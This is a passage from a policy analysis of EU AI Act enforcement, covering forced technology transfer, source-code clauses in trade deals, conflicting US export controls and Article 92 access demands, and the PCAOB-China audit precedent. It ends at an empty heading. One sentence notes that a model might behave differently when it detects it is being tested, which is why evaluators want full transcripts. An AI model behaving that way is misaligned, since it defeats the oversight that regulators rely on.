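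A general ban therefore looks unlikely for now. Open release has won users and trust abroad for Chinese developers, and the government has left room for it. But registration gives officials advance notice of new releases, and the promised automatic licences depend on final rules that the ministries have not published. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the next generation of flagship models could easily fall under the licensing rule.

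If China withheld the weights of a new model but let its developer sell API access in Europe, the AI Office would be in much the same position as with an American closed model. It could test the product as a customer and demand deeper access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but the developer might need Beijing's approval to comply. If the developer kept the model inside China, the AI Office would have no product to test and probably no jurisdiction. It could study older weights, but would soon learn little from them about the newest models.

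### Leverage over sellers and publishers

A company that only publishes weights still has duties under the AI Act, but the Commission would find it much harder to enforce them. A developer that sells subscriptions or cloud services in Europe has customers to lose and may have money there that the Commission can reach, while one that gives its model away may have neither. A Chinese court is also unlikely to enforce an EU fine.

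Removing the model from the market would also achieve less, since downloaded copies keep working. Thousands of open-weight variants without safeguards already circulate, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. European users would bear most of the cost of a ban. The German search engine Ecosia recently replaced Mistral's models with open ones, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and says this roughly halved its costs, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*.

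Many Chinese developers both publish weights and sell access to their models, which gives the Commission more leverage. DeepSeek publishes weights but also runs an app and sells API access, while Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud. The Commission could threaten those sales to get documents about the published model. It could also approach the app stores and cloud companies that carry these services, as Kamp did with Apple and Google, although the AI Act's corrective measures are directed at the provider, not at those companies.

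A developer can also try to avoid EU regulation through its licence. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under terms that exclude the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. The AI Office can easily fine that company, but the company has never seen the training data or the developer's internal tests.

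## Whether regulatory review can become forced technology transfer

Anyone who examines a frontier model closely learns things that the developer's rivals would like to know. Trade lawyers use the term "forced technology transfer" when a foreign company has to give up such know-how as a formal or informal condition of entering a market. The best-known accusations concern China and older industries, such as cars and aircraft. As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have shown that the EU's AI Office passed a developer's secrets to a European competitor, so the case against EU access is based on what could happen.

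### How knowledge gets from a regulator to a competitor

Forced technology transfer starts with a licence or approval that requires disclosure. This requirement gives a government leverage only if the company wants access to the market more than it wants to keep its technology secret. Car makers wanted access to China enough to accept local partners. OpenAI and Anthropic ban users in China, so Chinese officials have no licence to withhold from them. Both companies would, however, lose a great deal if they left Europe.

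Someone then has to read and understand the material. An official who checks a turbine maker's drawings against a form may hold a valuable secret without recognising it. Outside experts are more likely to recognise it, but they are also more likely to have worked for a competitor or to join one later.

The knowledge can reach that competitor if the government orders the company to share it with a local partner, someone leaks a file, or an expert takes what she remembers to a new job. The competitor also needs the staff, money and equipment to use it.

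Model weights make this kind of transfer easier, because anyone with enough chips could use a stolen copy at once without understanding the trillions of numbers in it. Training methods are more like the turbine drawings. A page on which mixture of data worked best could save a capable developer months, but would mean little to most officials. Ordinary API access gives away the least, since a competitor can usually buy the same access.

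### The evidence from China

The main official case against China is a report that the US Trade Representative published on 22 March 2018, after an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. According to King & Spalding's *Section 301 investigation update*, the report concluded that China used joint-venture requirements, investment restrictions, and administrative reviews and licensing to force or pressure American companies into transferring technology. The report put the harm to the American economy at no less than $50 billion a year. That figure covers all the practices in the report, including state-backed takeovers and hacking, so it doesn't show how much technology leaked through regulatory reviews.

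Many companies gave evidence anonymously and described oral demands from officials. Companies that feared retaliation would do this, but it leaves outsiders little to check. The Trade Representative was also building a case for tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* reports that President Trump's response included ordering a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over China's licensing practices. Published regulations set out those practices, which made them much easier to litigate than oral demands. No WTO panel is known to have ruled on the claim that Chinese officials used reviews to extract secrets.

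Business surveys give a rough idea of how common the pressure was. In the US-China Business Council's 2017 survey of its members, 19 per cent said they had been asked to transfer technology in the previous year. About a third of those companies named the central government as a source of the request, and a quarter named a local government. At least roughly two in five must therefore have been asked only by someone else, presumably a Chinese business partner. The council has only about 200 members, so the 19 per cent is a few dozen companies at most.

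Larger surveys found similar rates. In 2018, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai reported that 21 per cent of 434 companies felt pressure to transfer technology, rising to 44 per cent in aerospace. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed nearly 600 companies in 2019, and 20 per cent said they had felt compelled to transfer technology, twice the share two years earlier. All three surveys rely on companies' own accounts, so they can't show whether a competitor benefited.

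Jiang, Keller, Qiu and Ridley (2018) studied records of international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007 and found that technology spread to the ventures, their Chinese parent companies and other firms in the same industry. Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li (2020) compared the strengths and weaknesses of cars made by joint ventures with those of Chinese brands, and found that ownership links to a joint venture explained only 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the linked Chinese brands between 2001 and 2014. Shared suppliers and workers who changed jobs were also important channels, whether or not the companies had an ownership link.

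These studies are good evidence that joint ventures spread know-how, but an official who reads a file for a few weeks learns much less than engineers who work side by side for years. The Section 301 report is the only source cited here that deals directly with regulatory review, and that part relies mostly on anonymous testimony.

China has consistently denied the charge, saying that foreign companies shared technology under voluntary contracts and that no Chinese law required them to. That may well be true of the written law, but the American complaint was mainly about unwritten pressure.

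China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer and requires them to keep foreign investors' trade secrets confidential. The trade agreement that China and the United States signed the same month forbids either side from requiring or pressuring companies to transfer technology in return for an administrative approval. China also promised to request only the information its regulators need and to bar outside experts who compete with a company from seeing its files.

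It's hard to tell how well the bans work because informal pressure still leaves few traces. The end of many joint-venture requirements is better evidence of change. China dropped the requirement for passenger cars in 2022 and lifted its last limits on foreign ownership in manufacturing in November 2024. These changes closed the channel the economists had measured, but officials kept their licensing powers, which are what matter for AI services.

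### Trade agreements that protect source code

Governments also responded with clauses in trade agreements that forbid signatories to demand the source code of foreign software. Jones, Collins and six other academics, in *Written evidence* to a House of Lords inquiry, doubt that these clauses do much to prevent forced disclosure. The governments accused of forcing disclosure have not signed them, and a software company normally can't enforce a trade agreement itself, so it has to persuade its own government to bring a case.

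The wording varies, especially in what it lets regulators do:

| Agreement | What it protects | What regulators may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| US-Mexico-Canada, Article 19.16 | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | Code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
| Trans-Pacific (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | Changes to the code that are needed to comply with the law; there is no specific exception for investigations |
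| EU-UK, Article 207 | Source code | Code needed under competition law, or under laws on the public safety of users online, with safeguards against disclosure |
| EU-India, Article 9.9 | Source code | Code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement or court cases, with confidentiality safeguards; targeted access under competition law |

All of these agreements also contain general exceptions for aims such as protecting health, but a government that relies on one has to show that its measure was necessary.

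Critics say that even the broader exceptions come too late. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that a regulator may need the code to find grounds for an investigation. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the Indian agreement, arguing that it gives regulators no standing power to test high-risk systems before release or to audit them routinely. The criticism is fair for pre-release checks, but it understates the scope of the exceptions. The words "inspection" and "examination" don't imply wrongdoing, so a regulator could probably rely on them for a planned check of a particular product.

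The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warns that governments signing such clauses now may rule out audit methods they later need, because nobody yet knows how much developers will have to disclose for an audit of a complex AI system to work.

The clauses can also affect a law while it is being drafted. Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, warned in 2021 that the EU's negotiating position on source code would limit its ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). She later obtained internal Commission documents. According to a press report about them, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act, and a digital trade agreement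 led to narrower access for authorities and auditors.

A separate case supports part of this account. When a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for its trade department's papers on the AI Act, the Commission withheld some because they touched on a sensitive issue in its digital trade talks. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* found no manifest error in withholding them. The decision confirms that the Commission saw a link between the Act and the talks, but does not show that the talks changed the Act's text.

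Under the final Act, national authorities that check high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can see source code only if testing and documents have proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such condition when the AI Office investigates systemic risk. Even so, EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the EU's newer agreements with Singapore and Korea don't fully fit its digital laws and could weaken enforcement of those laws.

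### Do model weights count as source code?

Model weights are probably not source code. Jones and colleagues describe source code as the instructions that a programmer gives a computer. Programmers do not write a model's weights, which are produced by training and stored in a separate file.

Developers have a better argument that model weights are part of an "algorithm". Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the Canadian text of the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Running a model is a defined sequence of steps, mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights determine the result. A developer's lawyer could argue that the code cannot solve a problem without the weights, so the two together are the algorithm.

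But the agreement protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". The code specifies how to multiply the numbers but doesn't contain them. India's agreement with the United Kingdom is more explicit. Kushe reports that a footnote in it excludes algorithms expressed in other forms, such as documentation. She thinks the EU-India text, which has no such footnote, lets companies claim protection for a system's logic in any form. That reading seems a stretch, since the clause protects only source code.

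The point isn't settled. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review. If the ordinary reading holds, these clauses protect the filters around a closed model better than the model itself.

### Would a demand under Article 92 break these agreements?

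OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't rely on any of the four. The EU isn't a party to the North American or trans-Pacific agreement, and as of early December 2026 it has no known trade agreement in force with the United States or China that contains a source-code clause. The EU's promises to Britain, India and others protect software owned by companies from those places. A London developer that owned its own model could ask the British government to object, but the London subsidiary of an American company might not own the code.

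The wording of the North American exception is still a useful test of whether Article 92 resembles what governments elsewhere accept as ordinary regulation. An evaluation under Article 92 concerns a particular model, and the request must give its purpose and reasons, so it very likely qualifies as a specific "examination" or "inspection" under the exception. The AI Act's confidentiality rules should count as safeguards against disclosure.

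The British agreement is harder to apply because it refers to the safety of "users online". That covers an evaluation of whether a chatbot encourages its users to harm themselves, but a test of whether a model can break into a power station concerns the safety of other people, so the Commission would probably have to rely on the general exceptions. It would have the same problem under the trans-Pacific text if that text bound it. The trans-Pacific clause might not cover a restricted model such as Mythos 5 at all, because a model sold to selected partners is hardly mass-market software.

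### Telling a review from an extraction

The promises that China made in 2020 suggest what to look for, and they apply just as well to a European regulator:

- whether the authority states a purpose and asks only for what that purpose requires;
- who reads the material, and whether they have to keep it secret;
- whether competitors, or people likely to work for them, get to see it;
- how long the authority keeps it;
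- what the company can do if it leaks.

A procedure can fail one of these tests without being a cover for industrial policy, but failing several would be a serious warning sign, particularly if a local competitor then made unexplained progress.

The EU procedure does well at tying the AI Office's access to a regulatory purpose. Article 92 of the AI Act requires the office to explain each request, and the Commission's implementing regulation limits access to what suits the evaluation's objectives. A critic could answer that the AI Office is also charged with promoting European AI, so it has an interest in the European competitors of the American companies whose files it reads. Separate teams for evaluation and promotion would reduce this conflict, but the regulation doesn't require them.

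Officials and appointed experts read the material under review. EU law binds the officials to professional secrecy even after they leave. The European Commission extends that duty to the experts and can dismiss any who fail to protect confidential information.

Experts must stay independent of every provider throughout their appointment, but the regulation imposes no waiting period afterwards. Someone who has studied the internals of an American model could join a European developer the next month, bound only by a duty of secrecy that is hard to police. The regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who read the Commission's file for an accused company. If they go to work for that company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the documents.

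That file could expose a provider's information to a competitor. If the Commission brought a case against one provider and the file contained another's documents, the accused provider's outside experts could normally read them unredacted. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, where the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's value to the defence. It can also treat information as non-confidential if a provider doesn't mark and justify its secrets in time, so providers should label sensitive material from the start.

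The implementing regulation sets no deadline for deleting what the AI Office collects. It does apply Article 78(2) of the AI Act to outside experts, and that provision requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. The Commission decides when the data is no longer needed, and a court case could delay deletion for years.

Remedies are the weakest part of the regulation's protections for companies. It provides no compensation for a leak. A company could sue the EU for damages under the EU treaties' general rules, but it would have to prove a serious breach of the law and that the breach caused its loss. If a competitor released a similar model a year later, the company would find it very hard to prove where the idea came from.

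Under its published rules, China asks companies for training records and test answers, not weights, which is less of the technology than Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows regulators to request. But a company can't sell anything until it satisfies officials, so each month of delay increases the pressure to agree to requests that go beyond the rules, as Apple reportedly did when it accepted a filter on updates to its models.

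Officials and outside assessors in China must also keep trade secrets confidential. Chinese developers helped write the standard for the assessment, but that doesn't give them access to what other companies submit. Technology is more likely to be transferred through Apple's partnership with Alibaba, because Alibaba reportedly helped Apple train a model for China and is itself a leading developer. The partnership resembles the joint ventures that the economists studied. There is no public evidence that officials ordered Apple to share its methods, or that Alibaba learned anything valuable from those methods.

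The Interim Measures set no deadline for deleting a company's records. The Foreign Investment Law provides for punishing officials who leak trade secrets, but a foreign company that complained would be accusing the same government that approves its service. The EU can demand much more sensitive material than China's filing requires, but it also gives companies much better ways to resist.

### Trade secrets and the comparison with other regulators

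Developers have good reason to worry about any access that goes beyond the finished product. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* lists model weights, architectures and training methods among the assets best suited to trade-secret protection, which can last indefinitely. Unlike patent protection, however, it is permanently lost once the information becomes public. Jones and colleagues identify a less sympathetic concern, which is that an unfavorable audit could damage a developer's reputation.

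The usual reply is that other regulators already hold similar secrets. Drug regulators see how companies make their medicines, and bank supervisors see the models banks use to measure risk. Neither kind of oversight has stopped companies from inventing things. International trade law requires governments to protect the test data that drug companies submit for approval. Foreign companies routinely accept these reviews in Europe.

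The comparison works well for documents. A confidential report on how a developer tested its model is no more sensitive than a file on how to manufacture a vaccine, and the AI Office can protect it the same way. The comparison works less well for source code, which financial regulators haven't always been able to get. In 2015 the US futures regulator proposed letting its inspectors see the source code of automated trading firms without a subpoena. After the firms objected strongly, the regulator softened the plan, then withdrew it in 2020.

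The comparison with vaccine regulation mostly fails for model weights. A competitor that stole a vaccine file would still need a factory, trained staff and its own regulatory approval, while one that stole the weights would have the finished product. Evaluating the model on the developer's own servers avoids most of that risk, so if the AI Office insisted on a copy it didn't need, the accusation of forced technology transfer would be much harder to dismiss.

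## When two governments give a company opposite orders

As of early December 2026, no company is publicly known to have received a demand for access from the AI Office while an American order forbade it to comply. The Commerce Department withdrew its June order a month before the AI Office could compel anything. But both governments now have these powers, and a hypothetical case helps show what would happen if they used them at the same time.

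### A demand, a licence application and a refusal

Suppose a Californian company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU. In January 2027 the AI Office uses Article 92 of the AI Act to demand access to the company's newest model, which is on sale in Europe. The company has 30 days to give named officials in Brussels API access to the model with its safeguards off. The US Commerce Department has already sent the company an is-informed letter that requires a licence before any foreign national uses the model in that form.

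The company applies for a licence and asks the European Commission for more time. The American government normally has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so the European deadline would expire first, but the Commission would probably extend it.

While it waits, the Commission can request the company's own test reports. It can also ask to see the licence application, because a company that would prefer a refusal can make one more likely by describing the request in alarming terms. Finally, it can talk directly to the Commerce Department, where BIS will want to know who would use the login and who would see the answers. Only the Commission can give credible assurances about that.

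If Commerce still intends to deny the licence, BIS must first notify the company of this, and the company has 20 days to respond. After a denial, the company can appeal within the department. It has little chance of overturning the denial in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies.

The company then has four choices:

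| Choice | Direct cost | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Open the login without a licence | For each violation, a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a criminal fine of up to $1 million | Prison for the people responsible; loss of export privileges |
| Refuse the AI Office | A fine of up to €600 million | A second demand; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
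| Offer something narrower | Staff time and delay | Approval by both governments, or a fine if the Commission finds the offer inadequate |
| Withdraw the model from Europe | Up to €4 billion of revenue a year | A fine for the earlier refusal |

### Breaking American law

The American penalties in the table come from BIS's *Penalties*. The civil maximum normally rises with inflation every January, but Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the 2025 amount still applied in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed.

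A free login has no obvious transaction value, so the fixed amount would matter most. If BIS counted 200 test sessions as separate violations, the civil maximum would be

200 × $374,474 = $74.9 million.

Handing over the weights could cost far more, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction. If BIS valued the weights at a development cost of $1 billion, the maximum fine would be $2 billion. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawful exports to China, an amount BIS said reflected the maximum of twice the value of the sales, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026).

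No sensible board would open the login after a written refusal, and the fines would probably not be the deciding reason. Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully breaks export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and an employee who opened the login after such a refusal could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. If access to a model counts as an export, as the June letter assumed, a denial order could end all the company's foreign sales, including the European ones it was trying to protect.

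### Refusing the AI Office

The maximum European fine equals about 55 days of the company's European sales:

€600 million ÷ €4 billion × 365 = 55.

If the company keeps 20 per cent of its European revenue as profit, however, it earns €800 million a year there, and the maximum fine would take nine months of that profit. That would hurt, but the company would survive and nobody would go to prison.

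The Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a first refusal, because it has to keep the fine proportionate and the company could show that it had applied for a licence. A fine would also punish the company for a decision made in Washington, and it wouldn't get the AI Office the access it needs, since the company still couldn't open the login.

Restricting the model under Article 93 makes more sense as a safety measure. If the Commission can't check whether a model is safe enough to sell, it can argue that nobody should sell it in Europe until somebody has. A restriction would also give Washington a reason to reconsider, because an American company would lose European customers. But a criminal outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital, and European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere still had.

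### Narrowing the request or leaving

The company could offer to have its own American engineers run the AI Office's tests and send back only the scores, withholding the working attacks that the model produced. It could then apply for a new licence limited to those scores. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could approve the narrower exchange without reversing its first decision. The Commission could make the arrangement a binding commitment for the company.

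The AI Office would lose some independence under this compromise, because it would have to trust the people running the tests. Scores alone may be enough to estimate how often a model completes a cyberattack, but they are much less useful if the AI Office suspects that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, since an evaluator would then want to read the full transcripts.

Withdrawing from Europe entirely would cost the company more than any single fine, but it could remove only its newest model and keep selling older ones. If the older models retained three-quarters of its European revenue, it would still lose €1 billion a year, more than the maximum fine. The company could also still be fined for a refusal that happened while the model was on sale.

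The company would therefore almost certainly obey the US government and negotiate with the Commission. The Commission should probably accept a narrower evaluation if it answers the main question, and keep a market restriction in reserve in case it doesn't. The danger for the AI Office is that companies learn to expect this. A developer that dislikes outside testing could then welcome a US refusal to grant the licence, so the Commission should examine how hard the company tried to get it.

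### Foreign compulsion as a defence

The company's lawyers would look for a legal doctrine that excuses it from following one government's order. Several exist, but each governs only how far the courts of one legal system defer to another, and no court has authority over both the Commission and the Commerce Department.

The most natural argument is foreign compulsion, the claim that a company shouldn't be punished for something another state forced it to do. The US Supreme Court gave this argument some weight in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss holding company failed to produce bank records because Swiss law made disclosure a crime. The court held that the judge should not have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried in good faith to get the records and its failure wasn't wilful.

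EU law has a related defence in competition cases. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice said that the competition rules don't apply to conduct that national law requires of a company, if the law leaves it no room to compete. That case was about the law of an EU member state. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters invoked an American statute that exempted their export association from US antitrust law. The Court replied that the statute allowed their conduct but didn't require it, so US and EU law did not contradict each other, and the Court didn't have to decide what would happen if they did.

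A more recent ruling is less encouraging for companies. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a Commission demand for emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept on servers in China. Nuctech had argued that Chinese law barred it from handing them over. The ruling was only an interim order in a subsidies investigation, but it suggests that European judges won't readily accept a foreign legal ban as an excuse.

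Under the AI Act, a company that knowingly refuses access probably acts intentionally even if the US government has left it no choice. Arguing that it was compelled would therefore be more likely to reduce the fine than to avoid it. If the company instead gave access, the same argument would not help it in the United States. US export rules have no general exception for disclosures that a foreign regulator demands, and in this case the Commerce Department would have refused the licence knowing exactly what the EU regulator wanted.

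### Comity and the *Aérospatiale* test

Comity is the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws and interests. The leading American case on evidence held abroad is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). People injured when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa sued its two manufacturers, both owned by the French state, and asked for documents. The manufacturers answered that the plaintiffs had to use the procedures of an international treaty, and that French law made it a crime to hand over the documents any other way.

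The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the treaty procedures were optional and that the French law didn't deprive an American court of the power to order production. The judge should instead weigh the interests in each case. The Court listed five factors:

- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
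- how far refusal would harm American interests, and disclosure the interests of the country where the information is.

If a European court applied the same test with the two sides reversed, the result would be close. The evidence is important, because the AI Office can't assess the worst case without it. The request is specific, since Article 92 requires the Office to state its purpose and the access it wants. But the model originated in California, which favours the company. The fourth factor depends on whether a narrower test would be enough, so a company strengthens its case by offering a good one. On the fifth, both governments would claim that their security is at stake, and a judge in Luxembourg is badly placed to decide that the Commerce Department has misjudged a danger to the United States.

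The test binds neither the Commission nor BIS. It was written for American judges deciding disputes over evidence, and EU courts have no settled equivalent. The company could best use it as an outline for its written response, because the same facts bear on proportionality. It would be awkward for American officials to complain that the Commission was ignoring American secrecy rules, because American courts have often ordered foreign companies to produce documents despite laws like the French one.

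### The EU blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. These include American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the Commission can add others. The American export rules aren't known to be on the list.

The Court of Justice explained the statute's limits in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland had ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank soon after the United States reimposed sanctions. Its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The Court held that the ban on complying with the sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. It also held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests it did so to obey the sanctions, the company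 must prove otherwise.

The Court then softened the rule by requiring a national court to consider, before it cancels the termination, whether doing so would cause the company disproportionate economic losses. The national court must also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions, as the statute allows, which Telekom Deutschland had not done.

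Adding the American export rules to the annex would do little for the AI Office. The statute mainly covers companies incorporated in the EU, so it would reach an American developer's Irish subsidiary but not the parent in California, which controls the model. It also wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution in the United States, so the subsidiary would just receive another order that its parent couldn't obey.

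Of the three doctrines, foreign compulsion would probably save a provider the most money, but only if the provider could show that it had seriously tried to get permission. The Swiss company's good faith in 1958 and the missing application in *Bank Melli* suggest that judges care about such efforts.

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers

The closest precedent for a negotiated solution took 20 years. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The law covers foreign auditors too. Inspectors read an auditor's working papers to check whether it did enough to confirm, for example, that a company's cash and customers exist.

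China refused to allow these inspections. Its officials said the working papers of Chinese companies could contain state secrets and foreign inspections on Chinese soil would infringe its sovereignty. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep the papers in China. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, also forbade anyone to give foreign regulators documents about securities business without official approval.

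The auditors faced conflicting demands from the two governments, much as an AI developer would. In December 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five international accounting networks for withholding papers that it wanted for fraud investigations. The firms said that Chinese law barred them from handing the papers over. In January 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month ban on four of them. He had little sympathy for the firms because they had taken on American-listed clients knowing that they might be unable to provide the papers. The European Commission could make the same argument about a developer that chooses to sell in Europe.

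The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, and in February 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each and agreed to provide documents through the Chinese regulator. A 2013 agreement had set up a similar channel for the PCAOB, but it covered individual enforcement cases, not regular inspections. So for years US regulators received some documents slowly, and only after a Chinese authority had looked at them.

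In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. During 2022 Congress was preparing to shorten the period to two years, and it did so that December.

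China changed its position as the deadline approached. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must lead any inspection. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff. Inspectors could look at some sensitive data but not take copies. More than 30 of them spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining the work of KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

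The inspections were worth having. The PCAOB reviewed eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven.

### Why the audit solution is hard to copy

The delisting law worked partly because its bans were automatic. American officials didn't have to decide each year whether to confront China, so Beijing couldn't avoid the bans by persuading them to wait. The AI Act has no automatic schedule, so the Commission must decide separately whether to demand access, impose a fine or restrict a model, and Washington can apply pressure before each decision.

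Beijing, the government with the secrecy rules, also had a lot to lose because it wanted its companies to keep raising money in New York. An American AI developer similarly wants to keep its European customers, but the US government may accept losing them if it thinks a model is dangerous in foreign hands. It can also retaliate, and European businesses depend on American models far more than American investors depended on Chinese shares.

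China could remove some of its most sensitive files from the dispute. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits outside the PCAOB's reach. A similar approach would work less well for AI models, because the most sensitive model is usually the one the regulator most needs to examine.

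Hong Kong also helped, because it is Chinese territory with its own legal system, and inspectors could work there without entering the mainland. Moving a model evaluation to another city wouldn't solve the problem, because an American order like the one of June 2026 depends on a person's nationality. Regulators also have less time to evaluate a frontier model, since it may no longer be on sale after two years, whereas an audit that old can still reveal fraud.

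Conflicting orders over AI may be easier to reconcile because the EU and the United States are allies and the AI Office can do much of its work without possessing anything sensitive. Rules that let inspectors look but not copy could work for evaluators who read source code on the developer's premises. But the two governments would have to agree on those rules, and nobody has publicly reported talks about an export licence for the AI Office.

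### American pressure on EU digital rules

The Trump administration opposed European technology regulation from its first weeks. In Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against tightening rules on American technology companies. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target those companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the final Code in July.

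The United States and the EU agreed on a trade deal in July 2025 and set out the details in a joint statement on 21 August. The United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The EU promised not to charge network usage fees, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, and the Commission said its digital rules had not been part of the deal.

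Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips against any country whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The export restrictions matter more for the AI Office than the tariffs do, because the threat shows that the President was willing to use export controls in a dispute over regulation. A licence refusal in the hypothetical case could have the same motive, and the Commission would struggle to prove it.

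Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that in December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI, and mentioned "fees or restrictions on foreign services". A restriction on Mistral would have affected the EU's best-known model developer. Later that month, the State Department barred four campaigners and Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

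The administration kept up the pressure through 2026 but also negotiated. In April Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he hoped to see "outcomes" from the EU on digital regulation (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). In June the EU adopted the two regulations that carry out its tariff promises (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026).

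The truce broke down in July, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. American lawmakers had already asked for an investigation into EU digital rules under Section 301, the trade law the first Trump administration used to impose tariffs on China, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). After the fine, Trump announced such an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

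Greer called the recent DMA measures "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. The DMA can require a company to open its systems or data to competitors. The AI Act doesn't do that, but the US administration could easily use the same language about a demand for model access.

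Trump had promised to start the investigation "immediately", but no official notice of it is publicly known. On 28 November, the Townhall opinion piece *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open it formally.

Other measures did go ahead. On 25 November, Greer proposed a 15 per cent tariff on the EU after a separate Section 301 investigation, which blamed 14 trading partners for industrial overcapacity. Digi24's *Reacția UE, după ce administrația Trump a propus aplicarea unei taxe vamale* reports that the tariff would start in January 2027 at the earliest and would help replace those that the US Supreme Court had struck down. According to TNOnline's *Comissário da UE rejeita nova proposta tarifária dos EUA*, the rate could rise to 20 per cent if Washington is dissatisfied with the talks or the EU's existing commitments. Although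 the tariff officially concerns industrial overcapacity, the possible increase could give American negotiators another threat to use in a dispute about digital rules.

When EU trade ministers spoke to Greer by video on 30 November, several raised a bill in Congress that would push allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterwards that allies must discuss and agree on export controls, without any sense that they are being imposed, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). He also said Greer was willing to keep talking. The EU and the US therefore have a channel for discussing export controls, but it deals with chips and China.

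### Did the pressure change AI Act enforcement?

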